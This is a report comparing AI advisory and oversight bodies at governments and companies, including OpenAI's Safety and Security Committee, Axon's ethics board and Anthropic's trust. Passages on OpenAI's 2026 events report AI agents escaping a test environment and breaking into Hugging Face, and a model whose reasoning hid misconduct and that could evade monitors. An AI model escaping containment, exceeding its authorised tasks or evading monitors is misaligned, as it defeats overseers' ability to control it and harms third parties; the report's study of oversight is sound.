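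On 29 November the institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. It warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted its conclusions to a parliamentary committee the next day. He also asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

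An American official who wants the centre closer to the White House could fairly cite that letter, because a small technical office got its warning to the head of government and then to the public in two days. But Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI, and the letter helped him argue for one. A better test of the institute's independence would be a finding that the Cabinet Office was introducing an unsafe AI system across the civil service, because the department would have a reason to keep that finding quiet.

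In September, Leung gave up her full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. She would also advise the government's new AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Few people know the institute better, but she helped to set it up, so as vice-chair she may have to judge her own earlier decisions. She also advises the government that funds the institute.

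The institute depends on AI developers as well as on ministers. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. The institute has no legal power to demand a model. Its board could regularly publish a list of the models the institute requested and when each arrived, but a government courting the same companies for investment might not welcome this.

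### What the Alan Turing Institute's trustees could do

Kyle could instruct the AI Security Institute because it was part of his department. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity with its own trustees, so he had to press it towards defence by letter, with its funding at stake. That separation made the pressure easier to see, though it did not protect the institute's income. The press reported the letter, and staff could take their complaint to the Charity Commission, a regulator outside Kyle's department.

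The commission checks whether trustees run a charity properly, so it could examine how the Turing's trustees had handled the minister's demand but not whether defence was the right subject for research. Trustees in England must use their own judgement in pursuing the charity's purposes, and a charity cannot exist simply to carry out government policy. The trustees could therefore accept defence work that advanced research in data science and AI, but would have had to refuse an instruction that did not.

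In practice, they had some room to bargain. They could have asked for several years of guaranteed funding in return for changing direction, which would have made the next letter less threatening. They could also have published their reasons for closing each project and said which ones they closed because of Kyle's demand.

A scientific advisory board could have helped to establish how much the minister changed at the institute. Suppose outside scientists had ranked all 104 of the institute's projects and published the ranking in spring 2025, before the letter. If the institute had later closed the fifth-ranked project and kept the sixtieth, anyone could have asked why. The 2026 review recommends reinstating outside scientific advice, which should help next time but comes too late to provide a ranking from before the letter.

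### Three international panels

Governments also get advice on AI from expert panels that don't belong to any single national institute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a scientific panel to help the European Commission enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to report each year on the evidence. A third panel advises the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that began with the UK's 2023 AI summit.

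| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The European Commission | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 30 governments, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominate one each |
| Size | Up to 60 | 40 | 33 seats |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years | None given in the list of members |
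| Conflicts of interest | Independence from every AI provider, and public declarations of interests | Disclosure of conflicts, and no UN employees | Serving officials and company executives can sit |
| Who controls the text | The panel writes its own alerts | The panel | The report's Chair |

The EU panel has the strictest test of independence. Its members must not depend on any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and may not take instructions from anyone. That goes further than the FDA's rule for trial committees, and it also excludes experts who depend on several developers at once. But the Act does not define independence, so the test's effect depends largely on how the Commission treats a professor whose laboratory receives computing time from a developer. If the Commission excludes everyone in that position, it may struggle to find 60 people who understand the largest models.

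The EU panel can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's most heavily regulated class. The panel must include its facts and reasons in the alert. The Commission may then investigate, and unlike any advisory board, it can demand documents and access to the model. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, which would give them the kind of access that the academics working with Facebook lacked.

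The Commission does not have to act on an alert. The Act gives the panel no right to publish one, and panel members have a duty of confidentiality. If the Commission ignored an alert because it was negotiating a trade deal with the developer's home country, the public might not find out. Requiring the Commission to answer each alert in writing by a deadline would make alerts harder to ignore.

The UN panel on AI has no power to start an investigation, so its influence depends on its reports. Member states can nominate candidates, the Secretary-General proposes a list of 40, and the General Assembly approves it. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. A government could still lobby for a friendly expert, but it would gain only one or two of the 40 votes.

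The independence of the UN's AI panel is less secure when it comes to who helps write its reports. Its forty part-time experts need staff to draft for them, and whoever writes the first draft has some control over what the experts discuss. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative support and leave the content to the experts. They were unwilling to give that work to the UN's own office for digital technology and preferred to draw staff from several agencies. But they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so the founding resolution did not settle how the panel would make its rules. The panel's independence will depend partly on those rules.

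The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its panel is the most political of the three but has the least control over the report's contents. More than half of the 31 people on the report's July 2025 member list worked for governments or international bodies, and two seats were empty. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer.

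Panel members nominated by governments advise the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio, who makes the decisions. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gave the Chair the final say on the first report's scope, writers and wording. Governments that nominated panel members could read drafts and object, but they could not delete a paragraph. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's main climate reports line by line, which gives those summaries more political weight but makes them slower to agree.

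According to the abstract of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the experts collectively had "full discretion" over its content. The rules gave the Chair the final decision, so the experts had this discretion collectively only if he listened to the others. Giving one respected scientist this authority makes the text hard for a government to weaken, but it also gives whoever chooses the Chair more influence than all the governments that nominate the panel.

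The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to write the first report, kept him as Chair for 2025, and promised to provide the secretariat until the countries involved agreed on a permanent home. He also chaired the 2026 report, whose secretariat was inside the UK's AI Security Institute, according to IISD, a research organisation. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office. A British government that disliked a draft could appoint a different Chair for the next report or give the secretariat fewer staff, although the report's rules would prevent it from changing the wording. Moving the secretariat to an international body and letting the panel elect the Chair for a single term of several years would remove both options.

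## Case histories of advisory councils at technology companies

A company can set up an AI council without anyone's approval. It picks the members, writes the terms and can change both later, as DeepMind did with its health panel. Google, Axon and OpenAI each created a council that could only advise. Google's council collapsed over its membership before it had advised on anything. Most members of Axon's council resigned after the company broke a promise to consult them. OpenAI's council objected to a product that the company later shelved, though the company had several other reasons to shelve it.

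### Google's nine-day council

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss hard questions about its use of AI, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Kent Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the eight members would serve until the end of the year and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions and encouraged them to share general lessons in their other work.

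Five of the eight were academics, among them the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The other three were Dyan Gibbens, who ran a technology company working in energy and defence; William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

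The advisory council would have had little role in Google's hardest decisions. 9to5Google (2019) described an internal system in which one team assessed projects first, while senior experts and a council of executives handled the most difficult cases. The advisory council's outside members could discuss the same subjects, but Walker mentioned no right to see a particular case or receive a reply.

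On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James from the council, calling her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Fortune (2019). Almost a thousand people signed, including academics and others from outside the company, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to the top of Walker's post saying that the council couldn't "function as we wanted", so it was ending the council and would find other ways to get outside opinions.

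Fairness was on the council's agenda, and the people who signed this letter did not trust James to advise on how AI systems should treat groups to which they believed she was hostile. Critics of a company-appointed board usually have a different worry, that its members will be too friendly to the company.

Google had an argument for appointing James. Walker had promised "diverse perspectives", and a company with many conservative users has good reason to seek a conservative's views. Congress requires federal committees to balance points of view for similar reasons. But in the vaccine case, Judge Murphy looked for balance among people who knew the subject. Walker's description of James covered her experience of government and public policy but did not mention AI. Google had not published the expertise that each seat required, so it had no standard by which to defend her.

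Walker also did not explain how Google had found the eight members or whom else it had considered. If Google had published a shortlist and invited comments, it would have heard the objections to James before it appointed her. It might still have faced a protest over that one candidate, but the others could have started work.

The letter asked Google to remove one member, James, but Google closed the whole council, which it could do because no member had a protected term. A rule allowing removal only for cause would have helped James, since Google could have known her opinions when it chose her and could hardly call them misconduct a week later. Her critics would have hated that result, but a rule that protects an outspoken safety researcher from the company also protects a member whom the staff strongly oppose. Stronger protection therefore requires more care in the initial appointments.

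### Axon's promise to consult its board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, had an AI Ethics Board of experts in technology, policing and privacy from 2018 to 2022. Barry Friedman, who founded the Policing Project at New York University's law school, chaired it. Most accounts put the board's membership at 12, though Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) put it at 13. Members knew when they joined that they could only advise. But Friedman told The Markup (2023) that the board's operating principles required Axon to consult it before going public with a plan for armed drones.

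For most of that time the arrangement produced results. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists decisions that the nine resigning members believed they had influenced. Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool that collected data from social media, promoted laws to control licence plate readers (the cameras police use to track cars), and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The members were leaving in anger, so they had no reason to flatter Axon, although they may have wanted to show that their years on the board had been worthwhile. The decision on facial recognition is the most impressive, because Axon gave up a feature it could presumably have sold to its existing customers.

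Members also saw products while Axon was still deciding whether to develop them, and they could tell the public and legislators what was coming. The academics who studied Facebook had no comparable early view. Axon's managers may have been frank partly because the board could not stop them, as Adams and Ferreira's model would predict.

In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would have used only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. According to the Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers*, members thought Axon had not considered all the safety risks. They accepted that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need, and began writing a public report.

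On 2 June, shortly after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that streamed live video. For years, the board had warned Axon against live, continuous surveillance. Friedman said he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

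Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter at present was another person with a gun, and that the country needed something better (Fortune, 2022). He also said that the idea of a Taser drone belonged in the public conversation about school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). He had a point, since describing a weapon before building it gives the public more warning than consulting a dozen experts in private. Friedman replied that Axon had no need to bypass the board, because it could not have produced anything for a couple of years (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

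Nine members resigned together on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the small trial, so at least one member who resigned had not opposed it. For that person, the scale of the new plan or the broken promise must have mattered more than the idea of an armed drone.

Axon paused the project, but probably not because of the resignations alone. Al-Sibai reported in *Most of Company's Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones* that Axon was already pulling the plan, but that this was not enough to keep nine board members from leaving. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group, thanked both the board and the people who had protested on social media. It described the plan as thwarted only "for now" and disclosed that one of its own lawyers was among the nine. Axon faced both public criticism and the prospect of losing its board within the same four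 days, and nobody outside the company can say which mattered more.

The members who resigned gave up their early view of Axon's products. Smith regretted that they had left before Axon could address their technical questions, and promised to "continue to seek diverse perspectives", which left him free to choose whose perspectives to seek and on what terms. By September 2023, according to The Markup, Axon had bought a company that makes military drones. The old board would have expected to hear about the purchase in advance, even though buying a drone maker is not the same as putting armed drones in schools. The former members published a report that again accused Axon of breaking its promise, but they no longer had inside knowledge of what Axon might do next.

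The board had good access and could speak freely, but it could not hold Axon to its promise to consult. The operating principles could have set a penalty for breaking that promise. For example, Axon could have agreed to announce no new weapon until 30 days after receiving the board's written advice, and to pay a fixed sum to an agreed charity if it broke that rule. Smith would still have made the decision. If the drone needed two years of development, as Friedman estimated, a 30-day wait would have added at most 4% to the timetable.

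### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, published on 14 October 2025, introduced a group to advise the company on how ChatGPT and its video app Sora affect users' emotions and mental health. OpenAI chose the members, mostly researchers in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named eight: David Bickham, Mathilde Cerioli, Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, David Mohr, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross.

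OpenAI promised the members of its well-being council regular check-ins and recurring meetings. It also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not mention terms of office, grounds for removal or any right for members to publish their advice. The council is separate from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has formal powers. A French article, *Le « conseil du bien être » d'OpenAI vote à l'unanimité*, noted that OpenAI formed the council while facing lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and that none of the members specialised in preventing suicide.

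OpenAI had already consulted individual members of the council when it built parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. According to OpenAI, their feedback changed the tone of those messages.

Within hours of the council's introduction, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, and he gave his staff no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

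The council's reaction is public only because unnamed people described it to the Wall Street Journal, whose article also ran in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Members had already expressed strong reservations when they met OpenAI's representatives in January 2026 and learned that the company was going ahead. They objected unanimously, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to reach the sexual content. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Journal's account describes agreement among the members but no formal vote, although The Decoder and others later reported a unanimous vote.

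| Date | What happened to the plan | Reasons given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI missed its first launch date | Errors in detecting users' ages |
| January 2026 | The council objected, and OpenAI still intended to launch | |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postponed the launch again | Higher-priority work, internal concerns, technical problems |
| Late March 2026 | OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely | Concerns among staff and investors, age checks, difficulties in training the model, a return to core products |

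The January objection came too late to explain the first delay, and the problem with age detection was reason enough for it. At one point OpenAI's system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT has roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let in as many as 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

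When OpenAI delayed its "adult mode" in early March, it said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. OpenAI shelved the plan later that month, and Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* relayed further reasons reported by the Financial Times. Investors saw little profit in the plan compared with the risk to the company's reputation. Employees doubted that erotica fitted the company's mission. Engineers had trouble filtering illegal material out of the training data.

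OpenAI was also dropping other products. It shut down Sora in the same week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), and it was preparing for a possible public offering. Because OpenAI was cutting side projects, it might have dropped adult mode even if the council had never existed.

There is some evidence that the council influenced the decision. OpenAI said it would conduct long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision, which responds to the council's warning about dependence in a way that better age checks alone would not have. The Journal also published the council's objection in March, between the second delay and the indefinite hold, so investors and employees could read it while OpenAI was still deciding. However, OpenAI's own staff had listed emotional overreliance among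 the risks, and the research may have been their idea. The council probably strengthened objections that other people shared. It is much less likely to have changed the decision alone, because OpenAI had heard its objection in January and kept going.

In September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI the next month, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Such lawsuits give OpenAI a reason to keep the plan on hold regardless of what its advisers think.

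By June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council listed six members and no longer included Johansen and Przybylski. They may have left for ordinary reasons, but OpenAI never published terms of office, so outsiders cannot tell whether they resigned, finished an agreed term or lost their seats.

The members knew enough about adult mode to object before OpenAI launched it, so their main limitation was that they had no stated right to publish. A leak is a poor substitute because the person who talks to a reporter takes a risk, and the public gets one memorable phrase instead of the council's full reasoning. That reasoning might have included conditions under which the members would have accepted the feature.

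### The case for advice without a veto

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping the final decision. Executives answer to directors, courts and customers for what a product does, whereas eight outside experts with a veto would answer to nobody. A council that blocked a set of parental controls because it disliked one of them would leave parents with none. A psychologist's expertise also does not settle what adults should be free to read. Some OpenAI employees worried that the ban on erotica followed the same logic as past bans on subjects such as homosexuality, and Altman wrote that the company was not the world's "elected moral police".

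But executives have their own interests. Altman had also suggested that erotica would increase OpenAI's growth and revenue. The argument from responsibility supports letting the company decide, but not keeping the advice secret, because people need to know what advisers told a company beforehand to hold it responsible for its decision.

Critics complain that such councils lend a company credibility without constraining it. MIT Technology Review wrote that Google had meant its council to help its public image, and Packt Hub thought Google wanted people to see it as an independent watchdog. A company gains from its advisers' reputations on the day it announces their names, and can later reject their advice without loss if nobody finds out. The complaint is not always fair. Axon's board had no veto, but it seems to have helped keep facial recognition off police body cameras for several years.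 Outsiders could better judge whether a council constrains a company if the company published each piece of advice with its response. Google promised only a summary of discussions, and OpenAI said it would share what came out of the work, without saying how much.

Without a rule of that kind, members who lose an argument can only go public or resign. Both work by embarrassing the company, so their effect depends on whether the people it needs are paying attention. Few companies depend on their advisers as much as on their engineers. Google closed its council three days after employees published their letter, and doubts among employees were one of the reported reasons for shelving adult mode.

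A council could therefore ask for the right to send its written advice to every employee. At a company with thousands of staff the advice would soon leak, and managers might show the council less as a result. But Axon's managers showed their board products they had not yet decided to build, even though they knew it could speak to the public.

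## Safety bodies with formal powers at AI developers, and how all the boards compare

OpenAI's well-being council could object to adult mode but could not stop it. The company's Safety and Security Committee, however, can order it to hold back a model. Anthropic and Meta have also given certain decisions to people outside management. These bodies act as governing boards for those decisions, though the company may still influence who sits on them, what they learn and how much help they have.

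In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) ask what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. They define an ethics board broadly as a group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so these questions apply to both advisory and decision-making boards.

A board's responsibilities could range from advising directors on strategy to serving as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points at which to intervene. But they warn that if a company's own teams rely on the board to assess risks, those teams may assess them less thoroughly. Suppose a safety team catches 90% of serious faults and a part-time board catches 30% of the rest, for a total of 93%. If the team relaxes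 and catches only 80%, the total falls to 86%, less than the team caught without a board. The power to halt releases is therefore not enough if board members have no time to check anything.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to lead the committee when the company created it in 2024. The other leaders were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, all OpenAI directors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and some of those would concern Altman's own launches.

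Its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices, after which OpenAI changed the committee's membership and powers. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named a new chair, Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, also had a seat. Altman was no longer a member but remained on the full board. The committee gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns.

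In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and agreed not to object in return for commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

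Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

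Kolter said these terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The new legal structure still matters because it resembles what Schuett and colleagues call an external board, a separate legal entity that deals with the company by contract. DeepMind's health panel did not have this protection.

However, the contract protects the Foundation only if the Foundation is willing to enforce it. If the company released a model without approval, the Foundation's directors would have to act against the company, and nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delays. If a delay cut the company's value by 5%, a $130 billion stake would lose $6.5 billion on paper.

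The attorney general is a more credible enforcer because he doesn't depend on OpenAI for his post. OpenAI must notify him before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and it needs his consent to end the memorandum. Disputes go to a state court in San Francisco. He also has a political interest in the company, since the memorandum emphasises the thousands of jobs OpenAI has brought to California. But California sued OpenAI over safety in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so this interest evidently hasn't stopped him from challenging the company.

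The memorandum is much less specific about the committee's members than about its powers. The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. But the memorandum has no rule on who picks the Foundation's own directors, how long committee members serve or on what grounds they can lose their seats. Committee members presumably come from the Foundation's board, since the committee is part of it. Kolter had to be chair when the restructuring took effect, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee him any term after that. OpenAI would have to notify the attorney general before weakening the committee's authority, but that clause does not cover replacing its members.

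### Directors who sit on both boards

In September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring. Two directors appointed that summer, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Both run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to be profiled on its website.

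One argument for this overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it than outsiders would, and that on safety they have the same duty in both roles, to consider only the mission. However, somebody must first decide whether a question concerns safety or business, and a director who has just approved a revenue target could easily see a launch date as business. The dual boards that Adams and Ferreira describe also lose their advantage if the two boards share members.

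The attorneys general wanted at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain published its review. Later that month Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer at the company.

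Christiano's appointment seems to meet Delaware's condition. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. California's wording differs slightly, requiring that "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, when the parties signed, Christiano would not count, and one of the existing directors would have to leave the company's board. If it means a director at the deadline, he counts. The second reading is more natural in practice, but the first would do more to reduce the overlap between the boards.

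Even with Christiano on the committee, directors who sit on both boards may still control it. If its other members have not changed since 2025, these directors hold three of the five seats and could outvote Kolter and Christiano on any question decided by simple majority.

Christiano knows the subject unusually well. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and later founded a research organisation in the same field. He also remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. The recusal needs to be broader than usual because results about OpenAI's rivals would be valuable to OpenAI. But testing models is the centre's main work, so he cannot help with much of it.

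### The committee's part in the events of 2026

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also often asked for more information before its final review, which delayed models too. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the court transcript, reports that he recalled no pushback.

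This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. How much the two delays mattered is hard to know, because Kolter did not name the models or give the reasons in his quoted testimony. A week's delay to a minor launch would count the same as a three-month delay to a flagship model. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that did OpenAI little harm.

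OpenAI faced a much harder challenge that summer. In July, AI agents that it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had received warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

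It is not public whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. Kolter was entitled to everything the company's board regularly received and to any extra safety information that managers shared with it. He had no right to information that managers did not share with the board. An automatic feed of incident reports would close that gap.

The committee's powers may also be poorly suited to this kind of incident. The agents did the damage during internal testing, so there was no release to halt. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, and its approval right covers "safety and security". But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to resuming a risky test.

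After the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Its main announcements about the summer's events credit the committee by name with no other role, and its two posts about pauses in model development do not mention the committee. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company paused some internal work on Astra, its next major model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run.

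OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the reasons for considering the model safe enough to release. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged a difficult trade-off. Astra respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, but its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. Reasonable experts could disagree about releasing such a model. Neither post mentions the committee either, so the public has management's view of the trade-off but not that of the committee responsible for checking it.

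Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee should therefore have had some part in Astra's release. It may have examined the release closely and agreed with it, managers may have ordered the pauses before the committee had to, or the committee may have received a briefing and asked few questions.

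The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, the model's successor, which OpenAI decided in September not to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell just short of the standard for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributed the decision to OpenAI. The decision shows that the company will sometimes hold back a model, but it is not evidence that the committee required this.

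OpenAI later described the process more loosely. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says safety determinations "may be" subject to the internal group's review and the committee's oversight, while the older framework does not use the word "may". The change could be careless drafting, but it concerns the committee's main function, and OpenAI could clarify it in a sentence.

The committee also seems to have little help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support their oversight. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending ten seconds on each would need almost five working weeks to skim them.

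The memorandum remedies this by requiring the company to give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. A lack of staff would therefore be as much the Foundation's fault as the company's. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If the Foundation's other directors share this view, they may not have asked the company for much.

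Some secrecy is reasonable, since a committee that discusses unfixed security flaws cannot publish its minutes. It could still add a short statement to the safety documents for each major model. The statement could give the date of the review, the reports the committee read, any conditions it set and whether its members agreed, none of which would help a hacker.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives outsiders power over who its directors are rather than over its releases. Under the terms it announced in September 2023, its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors it could elect was to rise over time and as Anthropic raised more money, until it reached a majority.

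Anthropic chose the first five trustees. After that, trustees elect their successors. They serve one-year terms and cannot have a financial stake in the company. A trustee who wants another term has to please the other trustees, not Anthropic's managers, so the short term does less harm than it did on DeepMind's panel. However, trustees may keep choosing people who think as they do. Christiano was among the first five, before he worked for the US government and joined OpenAI's committee. Few people have the necessary expertise, so some of the same people serve on bodies that oversee competing companies.

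The trust's influence is strong but slow. If trustees learned in May that Anthropic planned a dangerous launch in June, they could replace directors but would have no direct power to postpone the launch. They might also not learn of the plan at all. The 2023 terms entitle the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but this is not a right to see test results or incident reports. For those, the trustees depend on the directors they have elected, who depend on managers.

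A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic justified this as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement failed, which is a fair concern. But its announcement didn't give the percentages, and the trust's protection from shareholders depends on them. If the threshold were 80%, shareholders with slightly more than 20% of the votes could block an amendment, while at two thirds it would take just over a third.

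A stock market listing would change who casts those votes. Founders and early investors who accepted the trust could sell to funds that bought the shares only for returns. But thousands of scattered shareholders would find it harder to assemble a supermajority than a few large investors who know one another. Anyone judging the trust after a listing would need to check the voting rights of each share class and whether the company had changed the amendment rule beforehand.

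### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the clearest power of any company body, but over a narrow subject. It makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, as Schuett and colleagues note. If it rules that Meta should restore a post, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. Its broader policy recommendations are not binding, though Meta has promised to respond to them publicly.

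Meta pays for the board through a separate trust, to which it initially committed $130 million. The trustees formally appoint board members, who serve three-year terms, and can remove them for breaking the board's code of conduct but not for their rulings on content. Although Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the first members, a member who rules against it is much safer than one of Axon's or Google's advisers. Meta can still decline to put more money into the trust, and the board has to consider that when the existing money runs low.

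The board's best-known case showed that it could rule on a user's account but could not make Facebook answer its questions. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but ruled that the suspension could not be indefinite because the company's rules contained no such penalty. Facebook then set a term of two years. The company declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about how Facebook's design had affected the reach of Trump's posts.

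A similar body for AI models would be harder to run because a decision on a model may affect millions of users at once, whereas a ruling on one post affects little else and Meta can reverse it in minutes. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. The body would have to see the evidence before release, when the company has the most reason to rush the review.

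### The company bodies side by side

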